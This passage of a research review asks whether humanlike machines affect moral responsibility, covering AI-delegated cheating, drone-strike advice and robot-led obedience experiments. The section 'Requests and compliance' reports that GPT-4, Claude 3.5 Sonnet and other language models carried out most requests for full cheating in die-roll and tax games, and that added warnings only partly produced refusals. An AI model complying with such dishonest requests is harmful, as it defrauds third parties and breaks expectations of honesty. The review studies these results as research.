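The second experiment included a condition in which Bobby's smiling face was on the screen but Bobby could only watch. Control ratings in this condition averaged 69.74, not significantly lower than when people played alone. The partner's ability to act therefore reduced the feeling of control, while a friendly face by itself had little effect. In the first experiment, people's general tendency to anthropomorphise machines did not predict their ratings either. For an operator, this suggests that a machine's degree of independence may matter more than its appearance. But an emoji is a very weak form of expressive design, and a talking robot might have a stronger influence.

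### When a robot's action feels like one's own

Other experiments study a vicarious sense of agency, in which a person responds to someone else's action somewhat as if it were their own. Researchers infer this sense, too, from intentional binding. If a humanlike machine made it stronger, the operator might feel closer to the harm the machine did.

Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, used the clock task of Haggard and colleagues with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Participants judged a key press to have come later when a tone followed it, whether they or iCub had pressed the key. The estimated shift was about 19 milliseconds for their own presses and 11 for iCub's. Roselli and colleagues call the two effects comparable because the difference was not significant, but it came very close (p = .05)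 with only 31 participants. The shift for iCub's presses was larger in people more inclined to credit robots with intentions. The experiment did not include a less human-like robot, so it cannot show that iCub's human shape was responsible.

Sahaï and colleagues had people share a task with another person, a humanoid robot or a simple motorised device, according to *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues). People's time estimates for their own and their partner's actions were similar when the partner was the person or the humanoid robot. *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt more joint agency, or a sense of acting together, with the robot iCub after an introduction that presented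 it as having intentions.

Pascolini and colleagues came closest to changing a robot's expressiveness. They had 112 people play a short game with Cozmo, which tried to tap a cube before the player could pull it away. For half of them, Cozmo seemed to move on its own and showed a cheerful or disappointed animation after each round. The others saw the experimenter controlling it. Everyone then watched Cozmo press a key that produced a tone, and reproduced the interval between the press and the tone.

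People who had played with the lively Cozmo reproduced shorter intervals than those who had seen the experimenter at the controls (reported d = 0.62). They also rated Cozmo as having more of a mind (4.32 against 2.31 on a nine-point scale). For people who had seen the experimenter in control, Cozmo's key press had no more effect than a computer-generated signal. The lively Cozmo was both more emotional and apparently more independent, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered. A further analysis suggests that the effect depended on whether people explained Cozmo's behaviour by its intentions, rather than on whether they described its parts in human terms, such as "face" or "hands".

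These results do not support a clear prediction about harm. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people said they had less control when Bobby could act, yet their time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency (d = 0.24 and 0.28). In the 2022 shock experiment, people ordered more shocks if they felt less responsible, and if their time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency. If both links were causal, the first would lead an operator with a partner like Bobby to order more harm, and the second would lead them to order less. Le and colleagues think ratings capture a conscious judgment of responsibility, while time estimates capture how strongly people connect an action with its effect.

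The outcomes in all these robot experiments were also harmless to other people. Participants heard a tone, saw a balloon stop growing or lost some points in a game, so they had no guilt to avoid and no reason to shift responsibility onto the robot. The robots also mostly weren't carrying out a person's order, as a machine does when an operator tells it to fire. Cozmo and Bobby were partners who might act in the player's place, and iCub pressed a key at a time set by its program.

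### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how expressive a machine is and measured how much harm people order it to do to a third person. Such an experiment would most directly test whether a face, a voice or a display of emotion makes people more willing to use a machine for harm. The 2022 experiments measured such harm but used a plain robot, while Pascolini and colleagues changed a robot's expressiveness but measured reactions to a tone. Studies of requests for dishonest acts vary how people instruct a machine, and in the work on cadets, the AI system gives advice instead of carrying out orders.

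The claim that a humanlike machine would make it easier to order harm assumes that the machine's manner leads people to see intentions in it, that this weakens their sense of responsibility, and that feeling less responsible changes their orders. There is some evidence for the first two steps. The EEG experiment is evidence against the third, because people felt less responsible when they commanded a human but did not order more shocks.

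The 2022 procedure could be adapted to provide the missing test. The same robot would press the same button for every participant, with its face, voice and emotional displays switched on in some blocks of trials and off in others. It would have to obey equally reliably and seem equally independent in both versions, or the experiment would repeat the problem with the lively Cozmo. Its emotions would also have to be chosen carefully, because a robot that looks unhappy about an order is partly objecting to it and could have the opposite effect from one that looks eager. If expressiveness changed the number of shocks by only a fifth of a standard deviation, detecting this reliably would take about 200 people who tried both versions, several times as many as in either of the main 2022 experiments.

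## Does the way a machine takes instructions make wrongdoing easier to request?

In the shock experiments, participants always gave orders by pressing a button for "shock" or "no shock", so nobody could order a shock without knowing it. Many machines take vaguer instructions. A landlord can tell a pricing program to maximise income, and the program may end up fixing rents with other landlords even though the landlord never proposed it. In experiments on petty cheating, the delegation interface, meaning the way a person tells a machine what to do, has had a large effect on what people ask for.

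### Ways of asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured cheating with a die-roll task. Participants watched a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two for a 2 and so on. Ten honest reports earned 35 cents, and ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling outside the laboratory.

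In the first experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them, using one of three interfaces. A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those given the choice delegated. The results were almost the same as in the first. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

| How people reported or gave instructions | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
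|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Report each roll themselves | 95% |
| Explicit rules | State which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Choose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| General goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
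| Ordinary language | Write a message to a person or a chatbot | About 75% |

Delegation lowered honesty even when people had to spell out every false report, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Honesty dropped much more when people used the dial, and most of them asked for at least some cheating.

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast between interfaces. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who stopped one step short of full accuracy was classed as a partial cheat. People choosing settings at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the actual rate. But random choice cannot explain how many people chose "maximize profit". Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose that setting, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max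 Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

### Why a vague instruction helps

Köbis and colleagues think that people hold back from profitable lies partly because they want to see themselves, and be seen, as honest. Someone who writes a rule for cheating has to tell the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false report. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, co-author Zoe Rahwan compares using the dial to telling an accountant to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

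But the interfaces differed in many ways, so the experiments could not show which difference mattered. People might cheat more with a dial because they do not know exactly what the program will do, or because the dial's labels do not mention cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations separately in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, with 788 people and four versions of the dial. Two versions included a table showing what the program would report at each setting. One version with the table and one without it replaced the labels "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" with "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

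Seeing a table of what the program would do made no significant difference to the settings people chose. The average was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, where 7 meant all sixes. People with the table evidently paid attention to it, since they tried about seven or eight settings before choosing one, while the others tried about three. The new labels lowered the average from 4.80 to 3.56, and the most common choice changed from maximum profit (31 percent) to complete honesty (30 percent).

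So acceptable wording in the interface was enough for people to request cheating, even when they knew how the program would behave. This partly supports the explanation by Köbis and colleagues, but it also allows a more innocent one. Some people in a paid online experiment may have thought "maximize profit" was a legitimate option and seen nothing wrong with it until the label said "cheating". The results cannot separate them from people who knew it was wrong and preferred not to think about it. A fifth of the people who saw the word "cheating" still asked for as much of it as possible. Köbis and colleagues asked their own participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers.

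When people gave instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter requested cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. This result is hard to explain with either account, since a message to a chatbot can be as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had listed ordinary language among the interfaces that might make cheating easier to request. Perhaps it is harder to compose an evasive request than to pick one that somebody else has worded. The instructions also included a video of an agent carrying out honest and dishonest requests, which may have made it hard to pretend that a vague message was innocent.

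### Requests and compliance

People could instruct both human and machine agents in ordinary language, which made a fair comparison possible. Each of the 390 participants wrote one message for a person and one for a chatbot. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of it to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 percent. The difference was statistically reliable but small. Everyone wrote instructions for both agents, so some people may have kept the two requests alike to be consistent, which would hide part of a real difference.

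Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to the requests. Köbis and colleagues recruited other people to act as the human agents and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer of the request wanted. When the writer asked for complete cheating in the die-roll task, 42 percent of the human agents complied fully, while the language model GPT-4 did so 93 percent of the time. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The gap remained when people and models received messages written for the other kind of agent.

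In the tax game, however, human agents and GPT-4 each declared the whole income in 35 percent of cases when asked to declare none. But 39 percent of the human responses declared part of the income, which GPT-4 rarely did. People therefore often partly followed a dishonest order instead of rejecting it. An operator who replaces human subordinates with machines could lose that partial resistance even if the orders stayed the same.

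The researchers then tried to make models refuse by adding one of three warnings:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a statement that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest
- an outright ban on misreporting die rolls

The researchers placed each warning either in the system instructions, which a developer normally controls, or at the end of the user's message. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for complete cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. Each warning made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The three newer models still usually complied unless the outright ban appeared at the end of the user's message. That ban also worked best in the tax game, where the specific reminder had no significant effect if it appeared only in the system instructions.

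A user who wants to cheat will not add a ban on cheating. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of fraud and write a ban for it. These tests took place in December 2024 and January 2025, so the rates describe models that developers have since replaced. How an agent words its refusal may also affect what the user does next, but these experiments did not examine that.

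### Bringing in an AI to share the responsibility

In the die-roll task, delegating let people leave the lying to a program. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), tested whether people would also involve an AI in a selfish decision they could easily carry out alone. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the allocator, divides $10 with a recipient who has no say. Allocators could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 percent did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure.

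Allocators who involved the AI gave significantly less. People whom the researchers classed as prosocial, who would normally have given more, were more likely to involve it, so the difference was not caused by selfish people choosing the AI more often. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, though they may have persuaded themselves of this because they wanted an excuse. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI made it morally easier to keep the money, which would make it a moral buffer.

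The control condition compares a conversational system with a plain program doing the same job, so it comes closer to testing expressive design than anything in the die-roll studies. But ChatGPT also has a reputation for intelligence that the program lacked, and this alone could make people more likely to blame it.

Other findings are less consistent. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), from the German research centre RC Trust, reports the first results of a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. People made more generous choices in the dictator game when they delegated to an AI than when they played it themselves, but delegation made them less cooperative in three other games, where the outcome depends on what both players do. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found no significant difference in how often people delegated to human and artificial agents. Delegating to an AI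 also may not improve how allocators look to others. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered unfair splits even less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf.

### Guilt towards a humanlike machine

Marketing researchers have tested humanlike design more directly, in situations where a customer can cheat a business. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in four studies that people were more inclined to behave unethically when dealing with an AI or a robot than with a human employee. They attribute this to reduced anticipatory guilt, the guilt people expect to feel if they go through with something. In *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Behavior*, Kim and Duhachek describe one study in which people gave reasons for returning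 a product they no longer wanted. People were more likely to invent a reason, such as a defect, when an AI represented the company.

Giving the machine humanlike features, such as a human name, reduced the unethical behaviour by 18.5 percent, according to *Humanize your AI to reduce fraud*, a summary of the research by the marketing newsletter Science Says. This is a relative reduction, so it does not show how many people became honest.

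*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux et al., 2022) reports similar results for imagined billing errors. In one experiment, 303 people read that a shop had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report the error. The average was 5.60 for a human cashier, 5.03 for an AI checkout and 4.48 for an ordinary self-checkout machine. Expected guilt followed the same order, but the difference between the AI checkout (5.10) and the self-checkout machine (4.83) was not significant.

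Giroux and colleagues treat the AI checkout as the more humanlike machine, although it had no face or voice and participants only read that it used "automated intelligence". In a further study, 147 people first rated how humanlike they considered AI in general. Those who gave higher ratings were more willing to report an error made by an AI checkout and expected to feel guiltier if they kept quiet. The ratings explained less than 5 percent of the variation in willingness, and the researchers acknowledge that this was only a correlation. All their studies measured what people said they would do.

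These studies are weak evidence that a humanlike machine would discourage its operator from giving it harmful orders, because the machine represented the business that stood to lose money and did not carry out the wrongdoing for the customer. In the returns study, customers also lied directly to the machine. A friendly face may remind customers that they are cheating somebody when the machine represents the business, but it could just as well make them feel supported when the machine works for them.

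A machine's relationship to its user may matter as well as its appearance. *Unethical consumer behavior following artificial intelligence agent encounters* reports a field study and four scenario experiments in which consumers behaved less ethically with an AI presented as a servant than with one presented as a partner. The paper's explanation is moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards do not apply. But a "partner" in a shop is a cooperative member of staff, whereas someone planning a fraud might want an accomplice.

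### Does the format matter more than the face?

The effect of instruction format was measured by the share of people who requested cheating for real money, while much of the effect of humanlike design was measured by how willing people said they were to report a mistake. A drop in honesty from 75 to 15 percent is therefore not directly comparable with a half-point difference on a seven-point questionnaire.

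The experiments by Köbis and colleagues allow a better comparison because they varied both the format and the recipient of the instructions in the same task. Replacing explicit rules with a goal dial raised the share of people who requested cheating from about a quarter to about 85 percent. Telling people that their message would go to a person instead of a chatbot made no significant difference. A real person is presumably at least as humanlike as any machine with a face, so this suggests that a face would affect such requests much less than the format does.

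That inference has the same weakness as the human-robot comparison in the shock experiments. The human agents were strangers whom the people writing the instructions never saw or heard, so the agents could not show them pleasure or discomfort. A voice that responds while someone is writing a dishonest request might influence them more than knowing that a stranger will read it later. None of these studies varied the face or voice of the machine that would do the cheating.

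### From small frauds to violence

There are good reasons to doubt that these percentages apply to violence. Cheating in the die-roll task cost only the researchers a few cents, and in the tax game it cost a charity small change. People are probably more reluctant to cause injury, and an operator who orders a strike usually doesn't profit from it. However, soldiers and police officers may have authority, training and fear to justify an order that no participant in an online study could justify.

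A vague instruction is useful as cover only if it has an innocent reading, as "maximize profit" does. An order to shoot a particular person has none, however the operator enters it. But people who direct force do not always choose individual targets. Told to "clear the building" or "protect the convoy at all costs", a sufficiently independent machine could kill people whom its operator would have hesitated to select one by one. Researchers could test whether the effect of vague goals extends to physical harm by replacing the buttons in the shock experiments with a dial between "minimize pain" and "maximize earnings".

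Giving vague instructions may also protect people from blame. Readers of the bank-hacking stories blamed a user less for asking the AI to make money than for ordering the theft. An operator might therefore prefer to give the AI a general goal, both because it feels less like wrongdoing and because others judge it less severely.

In the *Tempted to cheat* interview, Köbis recommends limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields, including law enforcement. Results from Engelmann and colleagues suggest that showing users beforehand what the machine will do would not be an adequate substitute, because people in their experiment could see the false reports in advance and requested them anyway. If the same applies to weapons, a control screen that describes a planned strike in neutral technical terms may do little to restrain the operator. Stating how many bystanders the strike is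 likely to kill might do more.

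## Do humanlike advisers and supervisors make people readier to harm?

In the cheating experiments, people told machines what to do, but a machine can also recommend a strike or order someone to hurt another person. A confident face and voice might make people readier to comply. People often defer to machines in such situations. In simulated drone strikes, they reversed most of their judgments when a machine disagreed with them, and in another experiment nearly everyone obeyed a robot that told them to give a stranger electric shocks. There is much less evidence that a humanlike design increases this influence.

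### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook and colleagues built their drone simulation to find out how far people would trust a machine's advice about killing. Participants first watched a slideshow of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also learned that sparing enemies would cost civilian lives, so they could not keep innocent people safe by never firing. Each participant then went through 12 trials:

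1. Eight aerial pictures of buildings flashed up for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four a wavy line, which meant civilian allies.
2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol. The participant had to say whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The machine gave its opinion. It agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, whatever the right answer was.
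4. The participant chose between enemies and allies again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The machine repeated its agreement or disagreement, and the participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. The machine did tell them at the start that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

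In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid that had a moving face, made gestures and varied its phrasing. About half had a life-sized robot in the room with them, and the others saw it projected on a screen at the same height. Students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the humanoid disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but after a disagreement only 53.8 percent of their answers were right, little better than chance.

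In earlier work, people were more willing to throw books in the trash at a robot's request when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen, which gave some reason to expect a physical robot to have more influence. Holbrook and colleagues found no such difference in identifications, decisions to fire or confidence, although students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent.

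Both versions had a face and a voice, so this experiment could not show whether either mattered. The second experiment, run online with 423 American adults, compared three machines on a screen. The first was the same animated humanoid. The second was a device with cameras and no face, which spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked identical to the second and explained the task aloud at the start, but then gave its advice only in a text box and did not react to people's choices.

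| | Expressive humanoid | Talking device | Device with text box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| How humanlike people found it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| How intelligent people found it (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 |

The humanoid and the talking device said the same things in the same voice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the humanoid's face and body. The face and body had no measurable effect, and people gave in to the device slightly more often than to the humanoid.

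The humanoid had slightly more influence than the text box. Out of every 1,000 disagreements, people would reverse 679 identifications with the humanoid and 651 with the text box. Replacing the humanoid with the text box would therefore prevent only 28 of the 679 reversals.

Even those 28 are uncertain, because each machine disagreed only about 850 times, and two samples of that size can easily differ by 2.8 percentage points by chance. Holbrook and colleagues used a statistical model that also includes the trials where the machine agreed. It gives a significant result for identifications (p = .011) and a borderline one for decisions to fire (p = .050). They think that even a modest effect deserves attention when lives are at stake and people make many such decisions.

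The experiment may also have been a weak test of expressive design, because people found the text-box machine only slightly less humanlike than the humanoid. Perhaps this was because they had already heard it speak. Holbrook and colleagues suggest another explanation. People may anthropomorphise machines by default and need mental effort to stop, and a hard task leaves them less effort to spare. If so, combat might make even a plain display seem somewhat humanlike.

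The machine's perceived competence mattered more than its humanlike form. In both experiments, people who rated the machine as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions. In the second, participants rated the machine's skill at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, though the machine had no skill. People did not rate the humanoid as significantly more intelligent than the text-box machine, although a face could in principle make a machine seem more competent.

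That might change with the task. Holbrook and colleagues point out that sorting images seems like a job for a machine, whether or not the machine has a face. If an operator had to judge whether a stranger meant to attack, a machine that could frown and follow people with its eyes might seem better qualified to advise.

Judging by the confidence ratings, the humanoid may have made disagreement less comfortable without making its advice more convincing. People who kept their answer despite the humanoid's advice lost 10.6 points of confidence on average, compared with 7.1 for those who did so with the text box. People who changed their answer gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text box.

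### Deferring to a machine is not the same as wanting to kill

The machine's disagreement could lead people to call off a strike or to make one. In both experiments, people were more likely to change their minds if they had first identified the target as enemies than if they had identified it as allies, so they were easier to talk out of a strike than into one. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation, and suggest that bad advice to do harm may influence people less than bad advice to hold back.

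So the reversal rates measure deference, which can lead to deaths whether it makes people attack or hold back. In the second experiment, people's first answers were right 65.0 percent of the time, but after a disagreement only 41.3 percent were right, which is worse than guessing. Because there were only two possible answers, the machine was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct one, so anyone who always gave in would have been right in only 35 percent of these trials. In the simulation, some of the errors killed allies, and others spared enemies who would go on to harm civilians.

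The machine's remarks could matter more than its face. The humanoid and the talking device both had prepared remarks, and might thank a participant for changing their mind or ask in surprise why someone was withdrawing when both had agreed that the targets were enemies. An adviser that questioned only withdrawals would presumably push its operator towards firing, while one that questioned only strikes would push them towards withdrawing. Holbrook and colleagues did not test the remarks separately.

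### Advice from a robot that cadets knew well

The volunteers in the drone research were students and online participants who met the machine for the first time that day. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a person for 21 of the cadets and a Furhat, a tabletop robot with a realistic human face, for the other 41. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats.

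At the end, the cadets had to choose who would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from losing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to losing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers (about 4 million deaths). The three options in between were compromises.

After each cadet chose, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing every civilian. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser then changed their choice, as did 20 of the 41 with the robot. On a scale where 1 spared all the civilians and 5 sacrificed them all, the median choice among all 62 cadets rose from 2 to 3. A few cadets said they had moved towards the advice but would not let every civilian die.

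The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the beginning, and only one was less protective.

The human and the robot thus had almost exactly the same influence, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice simply because the researchers asked them twice.

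The experiment is even less informative about expressive design. The final advice came in writing rather than through the Furhat's face and voice, and every cadet in the robot group had worked with the same face. Three months of spoken cooperation may have given the written advice more weight, but showing this would require a comparison group that worked with a plain machine.

Cadets advised by a robot changed their choices at the same rate as those advised by a human, but the two groups explained their choices differently. In written comments quoted in *Robots in the moral loop*, several cadets with the robot doubted that it could make moral judgments. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Cadets with the human adviser sometimes rejected his opinion, but none doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning. What people say about trusting a machine may therefore be a poor guide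 to whether they will follow it.

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found that advice from an AI and from a human had similar effects, in nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but advice to produce the best overall outcome had little effect. This fits the drone experiments, in which it was easier to talk people out of a strike than into one. The cadets followed advice in both directions, but more of them changed their minds when it favoured civilians. It may therefore be easier for a machine to restrain people than to incite them. However, the cadets always received the advice to protect civilians second, and it brought many of them back to their original view.

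### Advice from a plain display

If a machine with no face or voice can change decisions about killing, expressive design can't be the main source of its influence. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with a simulated radar screen. In the difficult trials, the screen showed an enemy with 10, 20 or 30 allied soldiers nearby. If a cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but had a 10 to 50 percent chance of also killing the soldiers nearby, depending on their distance.

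The cadets could calculate which choice would lead to fewer expected deaths. With 20 soldiers at risk, an attack would kill four on average if the risk was 20 percent and six if it was 30 percent, compared with five deaths from holding fire. In one block of trials, the cadets had to work this out themselves, with only a coloured area on the screen to help them judge distance. In another, a coloured scale also displayed the risk. In the third, the system recommended "yes" or "no", based on which choice would lead to fewer deaths.

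The cadets attacked in about 54 percent of the difficult trials, and the kind of help they received did not significantly change how often they attacked overall. This is only weak evidence that they ignored the advice, because a cadet who followed every recommendation would also have attacked about half the time. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and risk, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie.

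A more informative measure is whether the cadets picked the option with fewer expected deaths. Across all trials, including easy ones, they did so 94.1 percent of the time with the least help, 92.6 percent with the risk scale and 95.8 percent with a recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was significant. The cadets' decisions were already so good that the system had little room to improve them, and the cadets could check much of its advice themselves.

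The display had a larger effect on how responsible cadets felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with the least help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Their time estimates, the indirect measure of the sense of agency, did not change significantly. Evidently, a machine without a face can lower an operator's stated responsibility just by highlighting "yes" or "no".

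A later experiment with cadets, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared an "aggressive" AI with a "conservative" one in a similar drone task. The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. They also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone. Since this was true even with the conservative AI, feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean that people will do more harm, as the shock experiments also suggested.

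Machines do not always have this influence. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that interprets images. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that the software made no detectable difference to their decisions. The situations were fairly simple, and people felt sure of what they saw. The Australian Army Research Centre warns against concluding from these results that such software would have no effect on a real battlefield.

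Uncertainty may explain the disagreement with Holbrook and colleagues. The drone task was meant to leave people unsure, and those who kept their answers after the machine contradicted them had started out more confident than those who changed them (about 67 points versus 50 in the second experiment). An operator who sees the target clearly may therefore ignore a machine's advice, while one looking at a blurred image may accept it, whether or not the machine has a face.

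### Orders from a robot

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a humanoid robot take the experimenter's place in a shortened version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people received orders from the robot and another 20 from a professor. All believed they were giving electric shocks to a person in the next room.

Because of modern ethical limits, the shocks stopped at the tenth button (150 volts). In each group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two people who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, while both who defied the robot stopped at the eighth. Maj says this was, as far as the team knows, the first study to show that people will harm another person because a robot tells them to.

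The result shows that a robot can get people to do something they believe is painful to someone else. It is much weaker evidence that robots have as much authority as humans. With 20 people in each group, obedience to the robot would have had to fall from 18 people to 11 for the difference to be significant on a standard test. The procedure was also unlikely to produce many refusals, since none of the 40 men in Milgram's 1963 experiment had stopped by 150 volts.

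Other Polish experiments suggest that this procedure makes most people obey almost regardless of the details. An earlier partial replication by Doliński and colleagues with a human experimenter, described by the British Psychological Society, also found 90 percent obedience. When Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues later varied the setting (a university or elsewhere) and the stated purpose (science or marketing), people still obeyed at about the rates Milgram had found. These results make it less surprising that replacing a professor with a robot made no difference.

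People may also have been obeying the researchers behind the robot. They had volunteered for a study and could assume that the university had put the robot in charge and approved its orders. Soldiers would similarly know that their commanders had put a robot in charge of them. The experiment did not include a loudspeaker or screen that gave the same orders, so it cannot show whether the robot's humanlike body made people more likely to obey.

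### Why robots often get less obedience than people

In less dramatic tasks, robots have usually had less authority than humans. Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked people to practise finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. Each time they tried to stop, up to four times, a coach urged them to continue. Its phrases were modelled on Milgram's and ended with the claim that it was "absolutely essential" to go on. There was no test, and the researchers were measuring how long people kept practising after first asking to stop.

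The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner) with a camera on top. On a 100-point scale of how humanlike a robot looks, Nao scores about 46, while Haring and colleagues put the modified Roomba at less than 1. Both robots spoke the same lines in the same synthetic voice. A second experiment, with US Air Force Academy cadets, added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, in case people had found the smaller robots too cute to obey.

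Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) compared the humanoid robot Pepper with a human supervisor in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance under human and humanoid robot supervision*. Participants had the dull job of changing the extensions of computer files. If they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor encouraged them to go on.

| Task | What researchers measured | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
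|---|---|---|---|
| Giving shocks | People who pressed all ten buttons | 90% | 90% |
| Changing file extensions | People who obeyed | 75% | 63% |
| Radar practice, 60 civilians | Extra minutes after first asking to stop | 21.5 | Nao 9.6, Roomba 9.8 |
| Radar practice, 91 cadets | Extra minutes after first asking to stop | 27.6 | Nao 8.8, Roomba 11.4, Baxter 7.8 |

In the radar task, people practised more than twice as long for the human coach as for any of the robots. The cadets, who lived under a strict chain of command, practised no longer for the robots than the civilians did. In the file task, people obeyed Pepper almost as often as they obeyed the human, but they changed an average of 224 files under Pepper's supervision and 355 under the human's, according to SWPS University. Some people may therefore obey a robot half-heartedly, much as the human agents in the tax game partly followed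 dishonest requests.

The radar experiments are the most relevant to expressive design because they compared robots with each other as well as with a human. Robots that looked more human did no better; differences between the robots were not significant, and on average the vacuum cleaner did at least as well as the humanoids. In the first experiment, people tended to practise longer when the coach was in the room than when it appeared on live video (about 15.6 minutes against 11.7), but the result was borderline.

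However, the robots differed in shape but had identical voices and behaviour, which Haring and colleagues suggest may have led people to see similar minds in them. They cite an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues in which people followed a robot's suggestions more often when it used gaze, gestures and physical closeness than when it used only its voice. Together with the drone experiments, this suggests that a machine's behaviour is more likely to matter than its resemblance to a person. But Haring and colleagues did not vary politeness, voice or gestures, and their coaches' feedback was so unhelpful that several participants complained about it. People may have lost patience sooner with an unhelpful robot than with an unhelpful person.

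It is still unclear why the robot matched the human in the shock experiment but not in the others. The shock experiment was small, and obedience was so high that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The tasks also put different pressures on people. Someone renaming files for an hour has plenty of time to wonder why they should listen to a robot, whereas each new shock is only slightly stronger than the last. Nobody in the file or radar tasks had a moral reason to stop, so a robot that is worse at keeping people at a boring job may not be worse at making them hurt someone.

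If robots do have less authority than people, replacing a human commander with a robot might make some soldiers more willing to refuse a harmful order. Giving the robot a more human face would not necessarily remove this advantage. In the radar task, the robots had less authority than the human coach by the same margin, whatever they looked like.

### Does a humanlike design usually increase trust?

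These experiments are few and some are small, so broader research on trust is a useful comparison. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that anthropomorphism reliably increased people's trust in robots. The 28 extra reversals per 1,000 that Holbrook and colleagues found with the humanoid are at least in the same direction. The radar experiments are harder to reconcile with the meta-analysis, although they measured whether people did as they were told, not whether they trusted the coach.

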